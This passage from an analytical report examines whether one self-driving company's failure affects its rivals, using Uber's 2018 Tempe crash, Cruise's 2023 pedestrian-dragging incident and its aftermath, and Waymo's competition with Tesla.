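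The outlet's sources were anonymous, and several were angry with the unit's leaders, so the link to the demonstration is uncertain. Uber gave investigators the same explanation about false alarms. The NTSB did not compare Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo system with other developers' practice, so that decision is weaker evidence of unusual risk tolerance than leaving one person in charge of such immature software.

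### A warning five days before the crash

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers. The Information later published the email. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and that several safety drivers seemed poorly trained. He wanted Uber to put a second person back in each car and shrink the fleet.

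Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber's safety drivers were taking control every one to three miles, that its cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles, and that the company had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove on a sidewalk.

Miller's numbers are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. At 84,000 miles a week, a collision every 15,000 miles would mean more than 20 a month. Yet the records Uber gave the NTSB show only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller may have included collisions under human control, or damage too minor to count as a crash.

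Five days was too short to show whether the executives would have acted on the email. Uber said its internal safety review after the crash included Miller's concerns, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). But employees had objected to the single safety driver the previous autumn, so the company already knew about that risk.

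### How far did rivalry with Waymo drive these choices?

Some of the evidence comes from Waymo's lawsuit accusing Uber of stealing its trade secrets. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer Uber had hired away from Google to run its self-driving unit, texted Kalanick that they were in a race and that "second place is first loser". Kalanick testified in February 2018 that he agreed, Levine and Somerville reported for Reuters. In another text, reported by CBS News, Levandowski proposed finding "all the shortcuts we can".

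These messages show an intense preoccupation with winning, but Waymo's lawyers chose them to support a claim of theft, and the shortcuts may have had nothing to do with safety. Both men had left Uber by the summer of 2017, before it cut the number of people in each car and restricted emergency braking.

The pressure continued after they left. Waymo's lead made Uber's managers afraid for their project and their jobs. Employees told Business Insider that the unit's leaders feared the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close a programme that was far behind its competitors. The leaders planned to take Khosrowshahi for a ride around April 2018, and some employees could earn large bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn’t Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) quotes a New York Times report that Uber also hoped to open a driverless service by the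 end of the year.

Rivalry is a good explanation for Uber's hurry, but it doesn't explain well why Uber dropped those particular precautions. Each of those decisions also had a practical reason, such as interference between radars or a tablet that simplified a task. Each decision made Uber rely more on the person behind the wheel, and Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to notice this. Cruise faced the same market leader, yet it had accepted the California permit that Uber refused.

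Uber was reacting to Waymo's lead, and there is no sign that Waymo had gained it by being less careful. This pressure also differed from the one that careful companies fear, which is falling behind a less careful rival.

### The crash on Mill Avenue

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route through Tempe. It was travelling at about 44 mph, just below the speed limit. Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what the driving software recorded:

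| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately moving along the next lane and stationary |
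| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never had a long enough track to determine that she was crossing the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently tracked them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

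When the software recognised an emergency and avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, it waited one second to rule out a false alarm and give the safety driver time to act. If hard braking could still prevent the crash after that, the software braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

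The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

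Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. But Thatcham Research, a British centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

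Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The systems differed mainly in how hard they could brake. Removing Uber's one-second delay would not have prevented the collision, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more.

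### Whom the NTSB held responsible

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and too little protection against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, probably while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

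The employee comes first in that list, but the rest of the investigation implicates the company. Uber knew that its software was immature and that safety drivers used their phones. It had cameras that could have revealed the problem but hardly used them. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, wrote in a separate statement that everything about the crash was predictable except its exact time and place.

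Only the safety driver faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The NTSB also criticized Arizona. Less than three weeks before the crash, Ducey had signed an order that set some conditions for cars with nobody inside, but a company with a person in the car still did not have to apply for permission or explain how it would keep that person attentive. Twenty months after the crash, any other developer could still legally test there as Uber had.

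### Who stopped testing and who carried on

Uber suspended its road tests in every city the day after the crash. Toyota paused its American tests a day later, saying that the crash might have upset its test drivers. nuTonomy, which was testing in Boston, paused at the city's request. Nvidia, a chipmaker that supplied Uber, suspended its road tests nine days after the crash.

Ford and General Motors continued testing self-driving cars after the crash. Waymo would not discuss its plans at first but kept its cars on the road in Arizona, according to FreightWaves' *Should Uber get out of Waymo's way*.

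These decisions may reflect how much a pause would have disrupted each company's plans as much as how cautious it was. Waymo and General Motors were planning to open robotaxi services in 2018 and 2019. Toyota had no launch so close, so waiting would have affected it less. Continuing was not necessarily careless, because a company had little reason to stop if its cars did not share the faults of Uber's, though nobody outside the companies could check whether they did.

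Within a week of the crash, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said he was confident Waymo's cars would have handled the situation. On 27 March, Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover announced a plan to add up to 20,000 electric cars to Waymo's robotaxi fleet. The companies must have been negotiating before the crash, so the deal was not a response to it, but Waymo did not put off this very public expansion afterward.

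On 26 March, the day before that announcement, Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona but no other company's. Uber had already stopped testing voluntarily, so the order had little immediate effect, but the company abandoned its Arizona operation in May. About 200 people lost their jobs, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber to End Self-Driving Vehicle Testing in Arizona* (2018).

### Uber's reforms and the sale to Aurora

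Uber returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, after internal and external reviews. It had reversed almost every choice that the NTSB later criticised:

- Two people rode in each car, and a camera alerted both the safety driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- Volvo's warning and braking system stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
- The software no longer waited before emergency braking, and it braked hard even if it could only soften a collision.
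- It kept track of an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. Uber ran the test itself, and its engineers had studied the crash closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled other hazards.

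The company also created a safety department independent of its engineers and hired experienced safety managers to run it. Some employees told Business Insider in late 2018 that the culture had barely changed and that most of the same leaders remained in charge. A year later, however, the NTSB judged that the changes showed a real shift in Uber's approach.

Uber's attempt to save time had instead delayed its testing considerably. At its pace in late 2017, it would have driven more than 3 million test miles during the nine months that its cars were off the road. In November 2019 it was still testing on a single one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

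In April 2019, after the crash, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and the SoftBank Vision Fund still agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit. But in December 2020, Uber handed the unit over to Aurora, a smaller developer of self-driving vehicles, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The unit had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business, so the crash was not the only reason for the sale.

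### Guidance for other developers

Pennsylvania provides the best evidence that Uber's failure led officials to ask more of other companies. The state had no guidance on testing self-driving cars while Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. It published some in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's testing practices had significantly influenced them. Under the guidance, companies testing above 25 mph had to put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone safety driver enhanced training.

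The guidance was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied for approval, and officials asked each for more information before granting it. By late 2019 all six had two people in each car. The NTSB did not report how many did this before the crash, so some may already have been doing it.

The industry also wrote guidance through the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which Ford, General Motors, Toyota and the standards organisation SAE International founded in April 2019. Its first recommendations, published later that year, covered how to select, train and supervise safety drivers, the area in which Uber had failed most visibly. SAE International had already issued testing guidelines in 2015 that covered the training and oversight of safety drivers, so a complete lack of advice can't explain Uber's failings. The new recommendations were also voluntary, so another company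 could still ignore them.

NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, which describe how a company manages the risks of its cars, but it neither required them nor judged their quality. Only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments. It also urged Arizona to require an application from every company that wanted to test, including a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers.

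In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent letters asking for replies within 90 days. In June 2020, NHTSA launched a website where developers and states could volunteer information about testing. The self-assessments were still optional at the end of 2020. Federal legislation on self-driving cars had stalled, and compulsory crash reports did not begin until 2021.

### Which of the five routes does the crash support?

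The evidence is strongest for learning, though the public record mostly shows Uber learning from its own crash. The consortium's guidance suggests that other companies learned from it too, but does not show what they changed in their cars. There was also mild regulatory spillover, through Pennsylvania's guidance and Boston's request to nuTonomy. Neither Arizona nor the federal government had imposed a new common rule on testing by the end of 2020.

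Reputational spillover differed between the public and investors. In a survey by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in the spring of 2018. A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver assistance, five days after Herzberg's death, may have contributed to the rise. Investors had more at stake but were less worried. In May 2018, the SoftBank Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, which had not paused testing after Herzberg's death.

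There is no good evidence that Uber's loose practice pushed competitors to lower their safety standards. Within weeks of Uber's cut to one person per car, Waymo announced that it had taken people out of the driver's seat, but it had been working towards that step since 2013. It also had little reason to rush, because Uber's cars could barely drive 13 miles without help. In the models in the previous section, a reckless follower threatens a careful leader only if it is close enough to overtake, and Uber was too far behind.

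Waymo used the moment to set itself apart, but customers could not test Krafcik's assurance, and Waymo had few paying passengers to win over. When it opened a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, the cars still had safety drivers. It did not open a fully driverless service to the general public there until October 2020. Waymo may have taken this long because it learned from Uber's crash or was wary of public opinion, but its engineers may also have needed the time.

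## Why was Cruise suspended, and did its rivals suffer for it?

When Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix in October 2020, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was preparing to remove the safety drivers from its cars on the far more crowded streets of San Francisco. Cruise launched a driverless ride service there in September 2021 and began charging for it in June 2022. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and GM gave up on the business in December 2024. Cruise is a better test than Uber of whether one company's failure hurts its rivals, because Waymo was running the same kind of service on the same streets under the same two state regulators.

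### Two fleets in one city

Waymo applied for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in December 2022 and got it on 10 August 2023, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024). By then Cruise had been charging for fourteen months. It had also obtained permits in Phoenix, begun work on a service in Austin, and explored expanding to Nashville, Japan and Dubai, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. In its annual report for 2022, GM gave Cruise the goal of delivering its services "as soon as possible", but added that the pace would depend on safety.

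There is little sign that Cruise's head start made Waymo less careful. When Waymo applied for its permit, six months after Cruise began charging fares, it had already run a driverless service near Phoenix for two years, and San Francisco was an obvious next step. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that Waymo was trying to keep up.

In August 2023, Cruise had about 100 driverless cars on San Francisco's streets by day and 300 at night, while Waymo had about 250 cars in the city. Emergency services complained about both companies. City officials knew of almost 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars since the services began, according to City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), and believed the real number was much higher. Mission Local (2023) found that firefighters had filed about 50 reports of cars interfering with their work that year,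 most of them after May, when both companies were putting more cars on the road.

In the example KALW (2023) broadcast, a Waymo car crept towards a water line at a fire until the police managed to put it in park. Neither Waymo nor Cruise disclosed how often its cars got in firefighters' way, so we can't tell from these totals which company caused more trouble.

The CPUC nevertheless voted on 10 August to let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. The next evening, a line of stalled Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach neighbourhood. On 17 August, a Cruise car went through a green light and collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. KQED reported that the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and that Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The DMV did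 not ask Waymo to do the same.

Cruise kept expanding as far as this limit allowed and still planned to open in Los Angeles and other cities, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety. The crash happened on the night of 2 October, the day before the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet.

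### The crash at Fifth and Market

In a companion paper, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman reconstructed the crash from the Quinn Emanuel report and a technical analysis by the consulting firm Exponent. Cruise paid for both documents and removed confidential details from the Exponent analysis before publication. Koopman advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

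At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal, and crossed the Cruise car's lane. The software predicted she would clear its path in time, so the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane. Koopman points out that California's traffic rules call for slowing down near a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

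Oncoming traffic then forced the woman to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for a collision between two other road users, so the Cruise car did not slow down. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

The impact threw the woman into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet in front of it. By then the software was no longer tracking her steadily. The car could have stopped in time if it had braked immediately, but the software took about half a second to command hard braking. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and came to a stop.

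About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. The software had wrongly registered a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one rather than stay where it was. Its map also contained an error. Cruise later explained that the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

The woman was still under the car, which dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One of its wheels spun against her body. The software treated this as a fault and brought the car to a gradual stop 8.8 seconds after it first hit her. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

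As in Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software then lost track of her. Uber's fix, remembering an object's earlier positions, might not have helped here, because Cruise's software lost track of the woman when another car hit her, and it had no way to represent a collision between other road users.

### Choices that would have prevented the dragging

The simplest precaution would have been to keep the car still after any collision that might involve a person until a remote operator had checked the scene. Operators in Arizona were connected to the car's cameras within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, so software trained to recognise a trapped person could also have stopped the car. A safety driver would probably have felt the impact and shut the system down.

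Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over so quickly because the public and city officials had criticised them for blocking traffic. The Exponent report doesn't give this reason and mentions only the aim of reaching a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. If Koopman is right, the pressure behind this dangerous choice came from the public and city officials, not from Waymo.

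Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, for business and publicity reasons, and that the incidents with emergency services should have been a warning. But Waymo had also removed its safety drivers, and its cars drew the same kind of complaint. The incidents may be evidence that both companies moved too early, but not that Cruise took the greater risk.

Cruise's conduct after the crash is better evidence of its risk tolerance. On 3 October, its engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the cars' ability to detect people nearby or underneath. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles,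 but a car could also move with someone beneath it after a crash that involved no hit-and-run. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for three weeks, until the DMV suspended it, whereas Uber had stopped testing the day after the Tempe crash.

### What Cruise told officials and reporters

Early news reports said a robotaxi had hit a woman but didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct that story, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues that the car had driven on after its first stop, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise began briefing officials later that morning.

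Cruise left its public statement unchanged because executives feared more bad publicity. Its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, although senior members of the team knew by then that it had moved again.

For officials, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer any questions. Quinn Emanuel described what happened in each briefing on 3 October:

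| Audience | What Cruise showed | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Part of the full video, which a Cruise employee paused at the first impact and did not resume | No |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without technical problems | Yes, after officials noticed it and asked |
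| Reporters | A shorter video that left out the dragging | No |

The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video over a poor connection, but called the dispute beside the point because nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

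The law firm found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It did not interview any of the officials, so its evidence came from one side. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both GM and Cruise, and that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions.

Some of Cruise's own evidence makes an innocent mistake seem unlikely. Before the NHTSA meeting, a senior Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared answers in case anyone asked about it. Employees later recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Cruise did send NHTSA the full video that afternoon, which is hard to explain if it planned to hide the dragging from that agency. But the written crash reports it filed with NHTSA after one day and after ten days both left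 out the dragging, which a poor internet connection can't explain.

The blogger Dan Luu argues in his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise's behaviour was normal for a technology company and probably more open than that of most large ones. He attributes the scandal to a clash between that culture and the culture of safety-critical industries. This may explain why employees thought it was enough to let regulators watch a video, even though those regulators decided whether the company's cars could use public roads.

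Forbes published the first report of the dragging on 6 October, after a San Francisco politician told its reporter about it. On 10 October, the DMV demanded the full video. Cruise first showed the agency a different recording on 13 October, then supplied the right one when officials objected. At a meeting on 16 October, DMV and highway patrol officials accused Cruise of misleading them.

### How much did the silence matter?

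The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October but left in place its permit to test with a safety driver, according to the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers the commercial permit, gives two reasons, either of which was a legal ground for suspension. The department found that the cars were not safe for public operation, because one had driven on with a pedestrian underneath, increasing her risk of injury. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing that the car had driven on.

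Koopman thinks poor communication, rather than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. The timing supports this. The DMV had the full video on 13 October but suspended Cruise only 11 days later, although its rules required immediate action if a company's testing endangered the public. On 23 October, the governor's office told a political consultant working for Cruise that the DMV was angry and did not believe it had seen the full video.

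However, the department's conditions for lifting the suspension suggest that safety mattered more to it than disclosure. Five of the eight things it asked Cruise for concerned the car's behaviour or the company's safety procedures, such as an analysis of the cause and proof that any changes worked. Only two concerned Cruise's failure to share information.

The DMV's limited powers help to explain why both the crash and Cruise's silence mattered. The department could not yet force Cruise to run a smaller fleet, so the limit it set in August depended on the company's cooperation, and the department had to trust it. Once officials believed that Cruise had misled them, they would have found a second voluntary limit hard to defend. The crash would probably have led to some restriction anyway, but the loss of every driverless permit is hard to explain without the silence.

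This makes the suspension a weaker deterrent to taking risks. A competitor with equally immature software could conclude that it should be more open with regulators after a crash, without becoming any more cautious beforehand.

### Penalties and GM's exit

Cruise stopped all operations nationwide, including those with safety drivers, within weeks of the suspension. In November 2023 it recalled the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems, according to NHTSA. Vogt resigned that month. Nine other managers and staff left in December over the company's response to the crash, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. It reportedly agreed to pay the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

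The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations, Smart Cities Dive reported. The resulting fines were small:

- In June 2024, the CPUC approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information from it.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

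The fines came to about $2.1 million in total. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, so losing the driverless service and the year that followed cost far more than the fines. Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with safety drivers, but never again carried passengers without them.

On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and move Cruise's work into driver assistance for its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Bauranov, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, presents the closure as the end of a chain of events that began with the crash. The crash certainly delayed Cruise and damaged its credibility, but GM also expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and a company can decide to stop losing that much money without a scandal. Waymo's progress during Cruise's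 absence made catching up even more expensive.

### Did the suspension spread to Waymo?

An industry analyst remarked in 2023 that when one self-driving car company fails, the others suffer too, but when one succeeds, only that company benefits. Vogt made a similar point when he called the DMV's director on the morning of the suspension and asked whether this was what the DMV wanted to do "for the industry".

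The suspension applied only to Cruise, KQED reported. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, tried to widen it the same day by repeating the city's call for the CPUC to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion for driverless cars, according to his office's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission did not reverse it. The city had opposed the expansion before the crash, so Chiu was using Cruise's failure to support an existing demand.

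Less than three months later, on 11 January 2024, the DMV allowed Waymo to extend its driverless service to parts of Los Angeles and more of the peninsula south of San Francisco. Waymo then asked the CPUC for permission to charge fares in those areas. In late February, the commission suspended the application for up to 120 days.

KTVU's *Waymo expansion request suspended in San Mateo and Los Angeles counties* linked the suspension to local leaders' concerns and the injury of a cyclist in San Francisco. Waymo called the suspension a normal part of the process. Insurance Journal explained that, under its rules, the commission suspends any application that staff have not approved within 30 days. Staff approved Waymo's on 1 March, 42 days after the company filed it. If Cruise's crash delayed the approval at all, it did so by less than two weeks.

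Five organisations had formally objected, including San Mateo County, Los Angeles's transportation department and a group of San Francisco taxi workers. They mostly argued that cities should have more say, that the commission should hold hearings, or that it should wait for new rules. They were objecting to the whole system of regulation, and some of the objections predated Cruise's crash. The commission also received 81 statements of support, many from disability groups, charities and business associations that Waymo had courted.

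The commission relies on the DMV to judge whether a car is safe to drive, and its staff checked only whether Waymo's plan for protecting passengers met the existing requirements. Waymo overstated that decision when it called the approval a "vote of confidence", as reported in Fortune's *Waymo hails ‘vote of confidence’ as California regulators authorize it to expand* (2024). Four of the objectors appealed, but CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024) found no legal error, and the commission upheld the approval in June. In May 2025, the CPUC let Waymo expand again, further down the peninsula and into San Jose (CPUC, 2025).

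Cruise's suspension had almost no effect on how California regulated Waymo over the next two years. Rules that applied to every developer in the state came only in 2026.

### Passengers, investors and public trust

Waymo's customers and investors were not deterred either. The company provided about 10,000 paid rides a week in August 2023, 100,000 a week in August 2024 and more than 250,000 a week by April 2025. In October 2024 it raised $5.6 billion from its parent company, Alphabet, and outside investors, its largest funding round until then.

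These figures do not rule out some damage, because Waymo might have grown faster if Cruise had never crashed. They also cover only people who chose to ride or invest, and the crash could have hurt rivals' reputations with everyone else on the road. Koopman wrote in 2024 that the industry faced a serious loss of trust among regulators, lawmakers and the public, which he attributed to the Cruise crash, other injuries and a stream of embarrassing news.

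AAA's annual national surveys show no such drop after the crash. The share of American drivers who said they were afraid of fully self-driving cars rose from 55% in early 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the crash, then fell to 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025. However, most respondents lived in places without robotaxis, so the surveys could easily have missed a change in San Francisco.

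Local evidence is less reassuring, but it is also more anecdotal. After the suspension, The Frisc described incidents at emergency scenes involving both companies' cars, including three Waymos that blocked another vehicle while firefighters tried to clear a street. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo. The attackers' motives are unclear, and residents already had reasons to be annoyed with Waymo's own cars.

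Waymo may have suffered so little because the two companies were easier to tell apart than the chemical producers in Barnett and King's study. The DMV could point to how a Cruise car had behaved and what Cruise had failed to disclose. Only two companies offered driverless rides in San Francisco, so passengers and officials were unlikely to confuse them.

### What Waymo gained from Cruise's absence

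After 24 October 2023, Waymo was the only company in California that could charge the public for driverless rides, but this probably contributed less to its growth than it might seem. Waymo still had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so it lacked cars more than customers. It was also growing in Phoenix and in Los Angeles, where Cruise had never opened a service to the public.

Waymo probably benefited more in the longer term. Cruise was its closest competitor, with backing from a large carmaker, GM, experience on the same streets and plans for many of the same cities. The suspension gave Waymo more than a year to build up its fleet, reputation and relations with officials without that competition. When GM withdrew, it named competition as one of its reasons.

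In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a larger lead allows the company in front to be more careful. Waymo's lead grew after October 2023, but its faster expansion is not evidence that it became more or less careful. Showing either would require records of a change in how Waymo tested its cars or decided when they were ready.

Some of Waymo's practices set it apart. It told the CPUC that it had trained emergency workers and planned more sessions. Its passenger safety plan described working with some public safety agencies to steer its cars away from active emergency scenes, although the commission's rules did not require the plan to cover this. These steps responded to complaints that both Waymo and Cruise had faced before the crash, so Waymo might have taken them even if Cruise had stayed in business.

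### Did other companies learn from the crash?

Koopman called on every robotaxi company to explain publicly how it was addressing the lessons of the crash. The most obvious lesson was that a car should not move after a collision until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath it or in its path.

Bauranov argues that companies did not learn from the Cruise crash. Eight months later, a Waymo car that hooked a metal barrier tried to pull over after the contact, as the Cruise car had done. In NHTSA's incident database, he found cases of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting pedestrians, cyclists and pets in the two years after the Cruise crash. He also describes other repeated errors. Passengers have opened doors into traffic several times, and Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in a single school year.

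Bauranov shows that the hazard persisted, but not how common it was. He doesn't count the cars that kept moving after a collision or those that correctly stayed still, and Waymo was driving far more miles by the end of the period. Moving after a collision can also be sensible. A car that stops in a traffic lane after brushing a plastic cone may cause another crash, and San Francisco had complained about blocked lanes. The barrier incident damaged property but injured no one, so Waymo's software may have handled it differently from a collision with a person. To find out whether Waymo had learned from Cruise, someone would need to compare how Waymo's software responded to similar collisions before and after October 2023.

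Other companies also had less information to learn from than after the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash. The fullest public account of the Cruise crash came from a law firm that Cruise had hired, and it did not cover the company's wider safety practices. Exponent's technical analysis described the car's behaviour in detail, but people outside the company saw only a redacted version. Robotaxi companies therefore had little of the outside help that the railroads in Dahlin and Baum's study received.

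The federal recall also applied only to Cruise, covering its 950 systems, and Bauranov notes that NHTSA has no power to order other operators to test for the same dangerous behaviour. He contrasts this with the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which investigators traced in part to iced-over speed sensors. Airbus then replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, other manufacturers tested their own, and aviation authorities required pilots around the world to train for high-altitude stalls. Waymo had no comparable obligation to check whether its cars would drive on with a person trapped underneath.

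## Has competition with Tesla made Waymo less cautious?

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, six months after GM gave up on Cruise. Waymo had started carrying passengers there in March. Over the next year and a half, Waymo's cars began to drive more boldly, and the company entered cities faster and took passengers onto freeways. It also recalled its software over problems with school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. Most of these changes have better explanations than pressure from Tesla to be less cautious, though such pressure could produce a similar sequence. Waymo also kept several precautions that slowed it down and lost it business.

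### How each company prepares a launch

An August 2025 Reuters article, republished by Carrier Management, compared the companies. Waymo maps each city in detail and combines cameras with other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Tesla relies on cameras, and its software turns their video directly into driving decisions. Tesla says this lets it skip much of the mapping and road testing. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts in April 2025 that once the system worked in a few American cities, it could work in the rest.

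| Practice | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras and other sensors | Cameras |
| Preparing a new city | Detailed maps, simulation, a closed course, then local streets | Less mapping and road testing, by its own account |
| On-board staff | Leave before the driverless service opens to the public | Still present on some public rides in September 2026 |
| Crash disclosure | Detailed public reports, and sometimes an early call to regulators | Takeovers by on-board staff fall outside the reporting that covers Waymo's driverless cars |
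| Safety data | Publishes comparisons with human drivers | Resists standardised reporting |

The two companies' approaches differed in Austin. Waymo began meeting local officials more than a year before its launch and gave demonstration rides to representatives of the Texas School for the Deaf. The school's superintendent had met Tesla's representatives only briefly and learned Tesla's launch date from the news. On the day Tesla launched, a Reuters reporter saw one of its robotaxis driving 40 to 45 mph in a 35 mph zone near the school, where a sign warned of deaf pedestrians.

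Tesla had also committed to a schedule. Musk had vowed to start the service in June, according to *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day* (Mathews, 2025). It began as a trial for selected fans, but a month later Musk told investors it would probably be available to half the US population by the end of the year.

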